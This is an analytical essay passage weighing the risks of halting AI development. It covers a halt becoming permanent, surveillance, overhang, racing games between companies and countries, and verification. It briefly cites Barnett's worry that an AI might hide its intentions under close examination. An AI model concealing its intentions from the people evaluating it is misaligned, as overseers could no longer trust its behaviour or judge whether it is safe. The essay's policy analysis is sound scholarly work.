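The argument that a halt to AI could be an existential catastrophe has three premises:

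1. Most of humanity's potential depends on advanced AI, or on technology that people could develop only with its help.
2. A sufficiently strict halt could become permanent.
3. A permanent halt would forfeit that potential, or leave humanity exposed to other dangers until one of them killed everyone.

If all three are true, a halt carries some risk of existential catastrophe. The current path carries such a risk too, so this alone is no reason to reject a halt. The comparison depends on how likely the halt is to become permanent and how bad a world without superintelligence would be.

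### What people could achieve without superintelligence

In a November 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said that "all the paths to really great futures" lead through superintelligence, and that it would be tragic never to develop it. This is much stronger than claiming that superintelligence would speed up progress. If human scientists could eventually cure ageing and send settlers to other stars without superintelligence, even a permanent ban on it would only delay those achievements.

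Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gives the fullest argument that a halt might last too long. In the discussion of the essay, one reader guessed that ending ageing would take 50 to 100 years with superintelligence and more than 1,000 years without it. The reader compared some medical procedures, such as replacing a whole body through successive transplants, to aircraft that human pilots cannot fly without automation. But flight computers are narrow tools, and a ban on superintelligence could allow their medical equivalents. Even if the guess is right, a delay of a thousand years is not a permanent loss.

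People also disagree about what humanity's potential is. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* points out that most ethical views support preventing extinction, but how much it matters to prevent stagnation depends on which future developments one values, and how much. Writers who worry about the long-term future often have in mind "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for having close to the maximum possible productive power and control over nature.

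If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10^17 lives. If people also settled the Virgo Supercluster, with as many around each star as on Earth, there would be about ten trillion times as many. For someone who measures the future by its number of good lives, a humanity that never leaves Earth loses almost all of its potential value, however happy its people are. Someone who thinks that a billion years of good lives on Earth would achieve most of what matters would not consider this a catastrophe.

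### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will impose legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He defines advanced AI as systems that can cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work. The estimate includes restrictions that governments would eventually lift, so it is not an estimate of permanent stagnation. Barnett discusses a permanent halt separately and does not find it particularly plausible.

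Governments deciding whether to join a worldwide halt would be responding to much of the same evidence, so they are more likely to all agree than if their decisions were independent. One reader assumed independence and thought the chance of a halt was practically zero. On that assumption, if ten powers had to agree and each had a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all would is one in ten million.

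Some past moratoriums on research ended within a few years, but others may last indefinitely. In 1974, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then soon resumed them under safety guidelines. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and lifted that pause about three years later. Bans on human cloning and on editing heritable human genes show no sign of ending.

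Barnett's best example of a temporary halt that became permanent is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy. The government announced it after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a complete phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and the government had only recently decided to run its reactors for longer. The example suggests that a temporary halt is likely to last if a strong political movement already wanted a permanent one.

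Stigma could create a mass political movement against AI. Bostrom told UnHerd that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, and that this could lead to a "permafrost", close to a permanent ban. At the time he thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and he still wanted people to be slightly more worried about AI than they were. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adds that a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if it results from technocratic judgement than from a mass movement. Campaigners may need public anger to get a ban passed, but the same anger would make it harder to lift.

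The people who enforce a ban may also have reasons to keep it. Inspectors' jobs and budgets would depend on it. An official who approved an AI that caused a disaster would take the blame, whereas nobody could name the patients who died because a cure came late. Barnett also expects the ban to draw support from people outside the agency who fear for their jobs or prefer the world as it is.

An agency could also set a standard that no company can meet. Barnett doubts that companies could prove a new AI safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because the AI might hide its intentions under close examination. MIRI's draft agreement and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both end when people judge that going further is safe, so how long each lasts depends on how much evidence those people demand. A limit on the probability of disaster would be easier to meet than a demand for proof, but governments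 would have to agree on that limit.

Repeated postponement could extend a halt even if everyone wanted it to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. People often give immediate downsides far more weight than distant ones. Suppose a committee gives the danger of launching superintelligence a weight of 10 if the launch is today and 4 if it is a year away, and gives the benefits a weight of 6 in both cases. The danger outweighs the benefits only for a launch today, so the committee chooses next year. When next year comes, the danger is immediate and has a weight of 10 again, so the committee postpones for another year.

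The same thing can happen without any inconsistency. If the decision-makers are always healthy adults who would personally gain from waiting several decades, a new group with the same interests will have replaced them by the time those decades have passed. Barnett adds that computing power could build up during a halt, and AI would then improve very suddenly once companies resumed training. A longer halt would lead to a larger jump, which would make the decision to end the halt more frightening.

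Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about postponement by a single dominant power, or by an international body with wide discretion over timing. He also considers a tightly enforced global ban especially likely to become permanent, because no developer could continue the work.

Finally, a ban could last because the government that enforces it can no longer be removed. Bostrom fears that a global enforcement system might become global totalitarianism. Barnett imagines that after centuries under a stable world government, people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Few would then want to break the ban, so the government would hardly need to enforce it.

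### The surveillance dilemma

In a forum debate about long AI moratoriums, one commenter argued that a lasting ban would lead to one of two existential catastrophes. Either scientific and technological progress would stop in general, or it would continue and make advanced AI steadily easier to build, until governments had to watch everyone and every computer all the time. The commenter did support a moratorium that governments eventually lifted, after years or decades.

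Barnett explains that enforcement would get harder as training AI gets cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, continued progress could bring the price back down within a decade. Better algorithms would also reduce the cost of training. If general AI improved as fast as the image recognition in Aguirre's example, and hardware prices halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $7,000 in ten years. Inspectors would find it much harder to locate every $7,000 computer than a billion-dollar data centre.

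Researchers can also discover better algorithms in small experiments and share them as text. To stop this, governments would have to restrict what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He quotes a scene from Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could let almost anyone cause mass destruction. In the scene, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer for analysis. If the computer finds something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can send the police.

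There are several ways to resist the dilemma. Governments could slow a narrow part of science, such as AI algorithms and the most advanced chips, while leaving medicine and energy research alone. A ban would hold as long as methods of detecting forbidden AI improved faster than methods of building it. Another of Barnett's readers pointed out that chip progress might also slow by itself, because sales pay for the research behind cheaper chips. If a ban made chips ten times more expensive, companies would sell fewer and have less reason to develop better ones.

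Other readers thought a taboo could do much to prevent AI development, since countries have prevented human cloning without a police state. Barnett replies that cloning is a much easier case. He estimates that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training a human-level AI could eventually cost about $1 million, and anyone could then copy it. AI also promises far greater wealth, runs on the same kind of chips as video games, and does not disgust people the way cloning does. These differences make a taboo on AI less reliable, but a taboo doesn't have to stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and the ban on such editing survived. With superintelligence, however, a single violation might be enough to end the ban or kill everyone.

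Another objection is that people would lift the ban rather than live under a global police state. If so, the dilemma is mostly an argument that a ban would end. Barnett replies that totalitarianism is not a far-fetched danger, since about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only free societies are possible. But a single government controlling the whole world would be new, and the existence of many rival autocracies is weak evidence that such a government is coming.

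The dilemma is therefore a weak objection to a twenty-year ban. It is a much stronger objection to a thousand-year ban, because supporters would need detection to stay ahead of every new way of building AI. That would probably require capable AI tools, which could make surveillance much easier. Bostrom told UnHerd that AI could work out what each citizen thinks of the government from their communications, and that a powerful enough regime might use such methods to make itself immune to overthrow. The current path is already producing AI that can do some of this, so a comparison has to count the risk of totalitarianism on both routes.

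### Other dangers while the halt lasts

If development halted permanently, humanity could also die out from another cause, since even a small constant risk eventually becomes fatal, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000.

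Bostrom told UnHerd that if biotechnology and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) advance before AI does, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could deal with the other two. To use invented numbers, suppose biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk of extinction and AI carries 20 percent. Facing all three gives a total risk of about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent if AI comes first and removes the other dangers. Waiting would have to cut AI's own risk from 20 percent to about 1 percent to be equally safe. Bostrom says the matter is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI.

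Supporters of a halt can reply that there are other ways to reduce the other existential risks. Governments could monitor for new diseases, stockpile vaccines and protective equipment, and reduce their nuclear arsenals. Settlements away from Earth could survive many disasters here. If such precautions lowered the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology to 3 percent each, waiting would only have to cut AI's risk from 20 to about 15 percent to be worthwhile. This reply works well for a temporary halt. For a permanent one, the precautions would have to bring the yearly risk close to zero and keep it there, even as people invented new technologies that nobody can yet assess.

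### Whether a long halt would end

Most people who want an open-ended ban, including Yudkowsky and Soares, do not want a permanent one. But they would not control a treaty once governments adopted it, and their intentions would not bind officials a century later.

They can also use the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* that a century's delay is tiny on a cosmic scale. This is persuasive on the impersonal view, although it does nothing for people who die during the delay. Barnett objects that it assumes civilisation would be as good after the halt as before it. He points out that decades of communist rule changed East Germany's political culture in ways still visible long after reunification. A century of strict enforcement might similarly leave people less free and less trusting. He argues that people who think human values are fragile when programmers try to give them to an AI should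 also worry about how those values might change over a very long halt. Barnett's objection is a good one against a delay of a million years, but a century of cultural change happens on every route.

Bans also tend to erode. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, despite the moratorium that began in 1958. Barnett lists that moratorium among those that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, but the treaty allowed underground tests, and France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Another of Barnett's readers expected an AI pause to end similarly, once countries with lax rules became capable enough that others had to compete with them. This is good evidence that a ban under an ordinary treaty would not be permanent, although a ban that fails has its own dangers. The argument for permanent stagnation, however, assumes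 a ban strict enough to prevent erosion, and the evidence has less force against that.

Extinction is certain to be irreversible, while people living under a ban might always lift it. To see how much this helps, suppose there is a chance u each year that people lift the ban and a chance s that some other disaster destroys humanity first. The probability that they lift the ban in time is approximately

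u/(u + s).

If a ban has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, the chance that an existential catastrophe happens first is 91 percent when the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, 50 percent when it is 0.1 percent, and 9 percent when it is 0.01 percent. A ban can therefore be catastrophic even if it could eventually be broken, provided a catastrophe is likely to happen before then. Bostrom told UnHerd that civilisation is unlikely to stay on track through a wait of a thousand years. If the ban had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, though, it would last about a century on average, and most of humanity's potential would survive it.

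### Four cases

The definition of existential catastrophe gives clear answers in some cases and not in others.

A 20-year halt with a fixed end is not an existential catastrophe. More than a billion people would die during it, but an existential catastrophe is defined by its effect on humanity's potential, and nearly all of that potential would remain. Someone who gives moral weight only to existing people might still consider the halt a terrible mistake, but they would be disagreeing about whether humanity's potential is the right thing to protect.

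A 100-year ban while other science continues is not an existential catastrophe either, provided that it ends. At a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 10 percent chance of dying out before the ban ended. Whether that chance is catastrophic depends on the question Greaves raised, whether to define a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. By the first definition, nothing is lost until the disaster happens, while by the second, the ban loses about 10 percent of expected value at the start. That loss is large, but most people would not call it drastic, and safer AI after the ban could more than make up for it.

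A permanent ban enforced by surveillance is the clearest candidate. Bostrom told UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia which nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough. People disagree about how much a secure life without freedom is worth. Someone who thinks freedom is essential to a good future would call the surveillance catastrophic even if superintelligence had nothing to offer, while someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might not, unless the ban also deprived people of a much better life. Whether it would depends partly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that nobody ever could, the ban forfeits only what people could have achieved without one.

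The hardest case is a rich, stable world with capable tools but no superintelligence, where people are free, have cured most diseases, and face almost no risk of extinction. Aguirre thinks people might lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools, and he would probably welcome this world. Bostrom would call it a tragedy if it never went further. Anyone who adds up the value of all possible lives would consider it an existential catastrophe, unless its tools were good enough to settle space, while those who think a good future mainly requires people to live well for as long as the Earth lasts would consider it a success.

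Choice also matters. If each generation could build superintelligence and freely decides not to, some people would say humanity has used its potential as it wished. Someone who counts the lives that never existed would reply that those people had no say. The definition of existential catastrophe cannot settle this, because it refers to "desirable" future development without specifying what is desirable.

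### How likely permanence would have to be

Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Let v be the value of permanent stagnation on this scale. Launching without a halt carries a risk p of extinction. A halt either becomes permanent, with probability q, or ends in a launch at a lower risk, p′. Ignoring the cost of delay and background risks, the halt is the worse choice if

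q > (p − p′)/(1 − p′ − v).

This holds when stagnation is worth less than a launch without a halt (v < 1 − p). Otherwise, even a halt certain to become permanent would be no worse than launching without one. The table assumes that p′ is 5 percent and shows how likely the halt must be to become permanent before it is the worse choice.

| Risk without a halt | Stagnation worth nothing | Stagnation worth a quarter of success | Stagnation worth three quarters of success |
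|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| 20% | 16% | 21% | 75% |
| 50% | 47% | 64% | Never the worse choice |

Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence is almost as good as one with it can support a halt even if it will probably become permanent, but anyone who thinks stagnation is as bad as extinction needs to be much more confident that the halt will end.

In this table, q is the chance that a long, open-ended restriction, once imposed, never ends. Barnett's range of 10 to 50 percent should not be used for q because it is the chance that governments impose such a restriction in the first place. If one in ten such restrictions became permanent, a halt would be the worse choice at a 10 percent launch risk when stagnation is worth at most a quarter as much as success, but the better choice at a 20 percent risk. If only one in a hundred became permanent, a halt would be the better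 choice in every case in the table.

The thresholds fall if the halt is long or does little to reduce the launch risk. With a 20 percent launch risk and stagnation worth nothing, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year during a 100-year halt lowers the threshold from 16 to about 7 percent. If safety research during the halt made no difference, so that p′ was also 20 percent, any chance of the halt becoming permanent would make it worse than launching for someone who values stagnation at less than 80 percent of success.

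## How attempts to slow down can fail

A halt can also fail because the work continues. People who design a slowdown assume that companies will obey it, rivals will join or stay behind, and somebody will lift it at the right time. In a hypothetical case, a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent if it went as designed, but raise it to 25 percent if botched. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above one in three.

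Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm, and calls them "many and quite plausible". He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the list is more useful for designing a slowdown than for deciding whether to have one.

### Where the work goes

A rule that binds only careful developers can let less careful ones get ahead. Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless one with a 40 percent risk, and the careful company has an 80 percent chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 20 percent. If a new law reduces that chance to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to 30 percent. Any delay the law causes would have to cut both companies' risks by a third to bring the overall risk back to 20 percent.

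The number of careless developers who could take over is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone. But few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model. As long as training one takes enormous data centres, governments have only a few places to monitor.

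Work can also move within a country, from civilian companies to the armed forces, if the law requiring a pause exempts national security. Bostrom expects the armed forces to emphasize destructive uses more and to face less democratic oversight. He thinks they might also be less competent at alignment, and that AI under military control could make a coup easier. A pause without this exemption would avoid these dangers, but the military would have to agree to inspections.

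### Politics and paperwork

Several of the failures Bostrom describes come from the campaign for a pause and can happen even if no pause follows. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, people may stop believing those who gave them. This would often be unfair, because someone who correctly warns of a 10 percent risk will see no catastrophe nine times out of ten. AI companies might unite against the campaign and play down the danger, and safety researchers could lose money and influence. Some campaigners might turn to violence. Opinions could also become too polarised for legislators to pass any careful law.

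Pausing too early uses up political support that people may need later, as Bostrom argues in his case for waiting until AGI exists. A long pause could cause a recession, and people who expect to get poorer may fight harder over existing resources.

Badly written rules can burden companies without reducing risk. For example, a fixed limit on training computation would gradually lose its effect as methods became more efficient, and Aguirre accepts that this is true of his own caps. Companies would still have to file reports, written by staff who might otherwise have worked on safety.

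Bostrom concedes that a failed campaign for a pause can do some good, because governments may pay for safety research as a more acceptable alternative or prepare more seriously for AGI.

### Accusations of cheating

An international pause gives each country a reason to suspect the others. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Honest countries could therefore look guilty. If inspectors checked 500 data centres every month, and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly reporting forbidden training, they would report about six violations a year even if nobody cheated.

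A country that believed such a report might attack. States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would normally attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

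Without an agreement, countries can have the same fears but no inspectors to investigate them. But an agreement makes suspicion more bitter because it adds a promise that a country can break. To limit the danger, negotiators would have to settle beforehand what happens after an alarm, such as a second inspection within days.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares a front-runner that uses up its lead, a moratorium imposed by one government, and an international prohibition. The table applies his list to each, and its rows on accusations and on ending too soon add to his comparison.

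| Danger | Front-runner uses its lead | Government moratorium | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers take over | Low while the lead lasts | Foreign rivals may continue | Low with tight enforcement, otherwise high |
| The military takes over | Low | High if the law exempts national security | Low if the ban covers all frontier AI |
| Paperwork replaces safety work | Low | Substantial | Substantial |
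| Accusations of cheating | Low, since nobody has promised anything | Mostly within the country | High |
| The pause lasts too long | Very unlikely | Possible | Most likely |
| The pause ends too soon | Likely | Likely if a foreign rival catches up | Depends on whether countries stay in |

The front-runner's pause is safest in nearly every row because it is so short. If the reasons for extra precautions are clear enough, the competitor that catches up might agree to stop as well, perhaps after some government pressure. Otherwise the pause ends when the competitor catches up.

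Instead of banning development, a government could allow it once a company meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but he expects officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

An international slowdown involves the hardest choice, which is how strictly to enforce it. Strict enforcement keeps developers from moving to another country but makes a permanent ban more likely. With loose enforcement, work continues in secret programmes and in the states that refused to join. An agreement to suspend only the largest training runs for a fixed period would avoid some of these problems but achieve less.

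### Overhang and the rule for resuming

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or known methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when a limit ends. Suppose the computing power available for AI quadruples every year, and governments halt training for two years while companies keep buying chips. When training resumes, companies can immediately use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as before. If researchers also make their methods 2.5 times more efficient each year, effective computing power increases 100-fold.

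The jump is harmful because people miss the steps in between, even though AI gets no further than it would have by that date without the halt. Without a halt, people would have had a year to get used to models trained with four times the computing power before anyone used sixteen times. Bostrom regards this lost experience with weaker AI as part of the danger. In his extreme case, the halt lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control them.

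The same growth can support safety research if the rules limit how fast companies may resume. Suppose a company has 1 unit of computing power before the halt and uses half of it for capability research. After two years it has 16 units. If it may resume only at the old pace, capability research again takes half a unit, now about 3 percent of the total, and the company can divide the other 15.5 units between customers and safety research. This share stays the same as long as the company's computing power keeps quadrupling every year. Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan uses this effect after a one-year halt. With no limit at restart, the company in the example could put 8 units into capability research, sixteen times as much as before.

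The rule for resuming therefore matters as much as the halt. It would have to limit capability, because half a unit of computing power achieves more once methods improve. With methods 6.25 times as efficient after two years, the company would need only 0.08 units, or half a percent of its computing power, to match the old pace. An inspector could easily fail to notice the company using that share, or even secretly using several times as much.

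A rule for resuming also needs a government able to enforce it, so it works only if the halt ends as planned. If an agreement collapses, each country has a large stock of chips and a reason to use them all. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger problem for international agreements, which could last for decades, than for shorter-lived American rules.

Some people reply that a halt would also reduce the overhang, because companies buy chips to train better models. If computing power only doubled each year during the halt, the jump after two years would be fourfold, and with growth of 50 percent a year it would be just over twofold. This reply is stronger for a long halt than for a short one, because investors who expect training to resume in two years may keep building data centres to be ready. Companies can also use new chips to serve existing models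 to more customers. A collapse in chip investment would reduce the overhang, but it would raise the risk of the recession that Bostrom fears.

### Two companies that can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two competing companies.

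Both companies advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. Each one's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either is advancing, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever, and the monthly risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. After both stop, the danger is over and they continue to earn money from what they have built. A company whose rival has stopped should continue as long as

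monthly growth in its own profit > monthly risk of disaster.

In an example with invented numbers, each month of progress raises a company's profit by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1.5 percent. The monthly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. When both companies advance, their profits grow by only about 0.5 percent a month, so together they would do best to stop after five months, when the monthly risk reaches 0.5 percent and the total risk is about 1 percent. But neither company will stop then, because it knows that its rival would continue alone to gain 2 percent a month. Both continue until month 20, with a total risk of 18 percent, and end up with profits only about 8 percent higher than if they had stopped at month five.

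At month 20 the race ends without any agreement. Each company can see immediately when the other stops, and knows that its rival would no longer gain by continuing alone, so it can stop without falling behind. In the general model, the technology always advances at least as far as a company would take it if its rival had never started, and never beyond the point where a company would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop for good. In this example, both limits are month 20.

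Stopping at month 20 depends on what each company knows about the other. Both must see a stop at once, and it must be common knowledge that both are rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax these assumptions one at a time:

- If news of a stop arrives too slowly, the companies may race until disaster is certain. In the example, a company whose rival takes three months to notice that it has stopped loses about 4 percent of its profits. With faster news they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat too far.
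- Each company may also suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version where both would stop immediately if they trusted each other. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, endless racing between rational companies becomes very unlikely.

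When trust between rivals is moderate, slightly faster monitoring can make things worse. Each side loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops, so neither wants to stop first. Much faster monitoring solves this problem. A government that introduces weak inspections and then gives up on them may therefore have tried the worst form of monitoring.

The model includes only the companies' own losses. In a disaster that killed everyone, the public would lose far more than the companies' profits, so even the date that suits both companies is too late for everyone else. The assumption that danger ends when development stops is also optimistic, since people can misuse a finished AI system.

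### Two countries that might prefer to pause

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control of its superintelligence. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that paused has none.

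Let P be a country's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, s the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and σ how much luck affects who wins. With B = (1 − s)/σ, a country does better by pausing when its rival also pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

It does better by pausing even when its rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

The table gives the thresholds from these formulas for two equally capable countries, so P is one half.

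| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races ("Trust"). Above 8.9 times, both pause without needing any assurance ("Safe Harmony").

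A large gap between the countries can produce a fourth outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the other races. With C at 2.5 and the other assumptions of the top row, this happens if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, while the laggard sees racing as its only chance to win.

These results refute the claim that racing is always in a country's interest, but they depend on a generous definition of pausing. In the model, a country that pauses still develops superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk, and one of the two countries always wins. If pausing left a 5 percent risk, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to about 2.0. The model also ends when one country wins, so it omits the danger from a loser that builds its own superintelligence later.

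The biggest simplification is that both countries face the same C and agree about it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work. Suppose, in the top row, one government thinks C is 5 and the other thinks it is 1. The second will race whatever happens. If the first knows this, it will race too, because 5 is below 8.9, although it would have preferred a joint pause. Persuading the less worried government that the danger is real might then achieve more than promising to cooperate.

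Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters by experts, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. They still think there is limited room for a moratorium at present. The polls are good evidence of public opinion. In October 2025, for example, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The evidence about governments is weaker, because later American policy has moved the other way.

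### Whether slowing is possible now

According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In 2025 it dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to assuming that W is 1. A government with these views could still slow AI for unrelated reasons. Bostrom's examples are taxes on data centres and restrictions on chip exports.

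There is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment, but this is one company's strategy. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing. If he is right, American leaders may be treating China as a rival that will never stop, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that belief is enough to keep both sides racing.

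With a lead of four to eight months, the United States could slow down briefly on its own, especially since Chinese companies would then have less to copy. But theft could greatly shorten the lead. The AI Futures Project says that American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so a race might give China the most powerful models soon after the United States built them. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could therefore be further ahead when its lead matters most.

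A company's lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also limits what its pause can achieve. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a halt has to begin before these models become dangerous. But if their developers depend on copying frontier models, a halt at the frontier would slow them too.

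OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop important training for a week or more and then restart it. The pauses were too short to create much overhang or to show whether rivals would exploit a longer pause. They also followed visible failures, whereas the stops in the racing models would have to happen before anything had gone wrong.

The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI. In Roussel and colleagues' "Trust" world, such talks could be decisive, because both governments already want to pause and only need to believe each other. In "Preemption", the talks would achieve little unless they changed how each side saw the danger. The two countries reached agreement on a narrow question in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either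 country to admit inspectors, as a pause on training would.

Verification is easiest within one country, where auditors inside the companies may be enough. The AI Futures Project suggests that AIs could do some of the auditing, since their memories can be wiped afterwards to protect a company's secrets. Between countries, each government has to assume that the other might tamper with the equipment. If they agreed to a pause tomorrow, before anyone had built hardware to verify it, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips to be sure that nobody was training AI. They would also have to find undeclared chips, or "dark compute".

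*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete system would need. Chips would limit how much computation a cluster could do, or would need a licence to keep working. A global registry would track chips from the factory, and sellers would have to check who was buying. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation. The registry and the checks on buyers resemble what governments already do for weapons and banking. The changes to chips are further off, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these tools are ready to use.

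Inspectors also have to be careful about what they reveal. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier racing model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing more about a rival's progress can lead developers to neglect safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies stop sooner when they can see each other clearly, but the companies in their model need to know only whether a rival has stopped. An inspector could therefore reassure a rival by confirming that a data centre was not training, while withholding how good the country's models were and so how close the race was.

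## What each route makes irreversible

A government that pauses AI development can usually resume it, but people might never be able to undo the launch of a superintelligence. So even someone who thinks a launch today would probably go well has a reason to wait if they expect to learn more about the danger, because they can decide whether to launch once they know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

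### When evidence is worth waiting for

Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and not launching is worth 0.5. Launching today carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.70. If people wait, they will learn whether the true risk is 5 or 55 percent, which are equally likely. At 5 percent they would launch, which is worth 0.95. At 55 percent a launch would be worth only 0.45, so they would not launch, which is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth the average of 0.95 and 0.5, or 0.725, so it beats launching today if the delay reduces that value by less than about 3.4 percent.

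The whole gain comes from refusing to launch when the risk turns out to be 55 percent. If not launching were worth only 0.4, people would launch even then, and waiting would be worth the average of 0.95 and 0.45, which is 0.70, the same as launching today. Whenever not launching is worth less than 0.45, the evidence cannot change the decision and has no value. People who intend to launch should therefore ask whether any result would stop them. In Bostrom's launch-or-never calculation, never launching is worth only about 0.03 on this scale, so hardly any evidence would justify refusing forever, though evidence could still justify a longer wait.

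Evidence also has to be reliable enough to act on. Suppose a test in the same example is right 80 percent of the time. After a bad result, the estimated risk is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 5 = 45 percent. Launching would still be worth 0.55, so people would launch whatever the test showed. A bad result would lead them to refuse only if the test were right more than 90 percent of the time.

The asymmetry is weaker for someone who cannot keep the choice open. If a company refuses to launch, a rival may launch instead. If the rival would go ahead at a 60 percent risk, refusing is worth 0.4 to the company, and the evidence in the example is again useless to it. The same evidence could be valuable to a group of governments able to stop both companies. People who die during the wait also lose the choice, and humanity would lose it if the pause became a permanent ban.

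### A launch policy instead of a launch date

Most of Bostrom's timing models fix the launch date in advance and assume developers learn nothing about their system along the way. In one model, developers can test the system. When AGI first exists, they consider it equally likely that an immediate launch would carry a risk of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Research then lowers the true risk, quickly at first and slowly later. Each time research cuts the remaining risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

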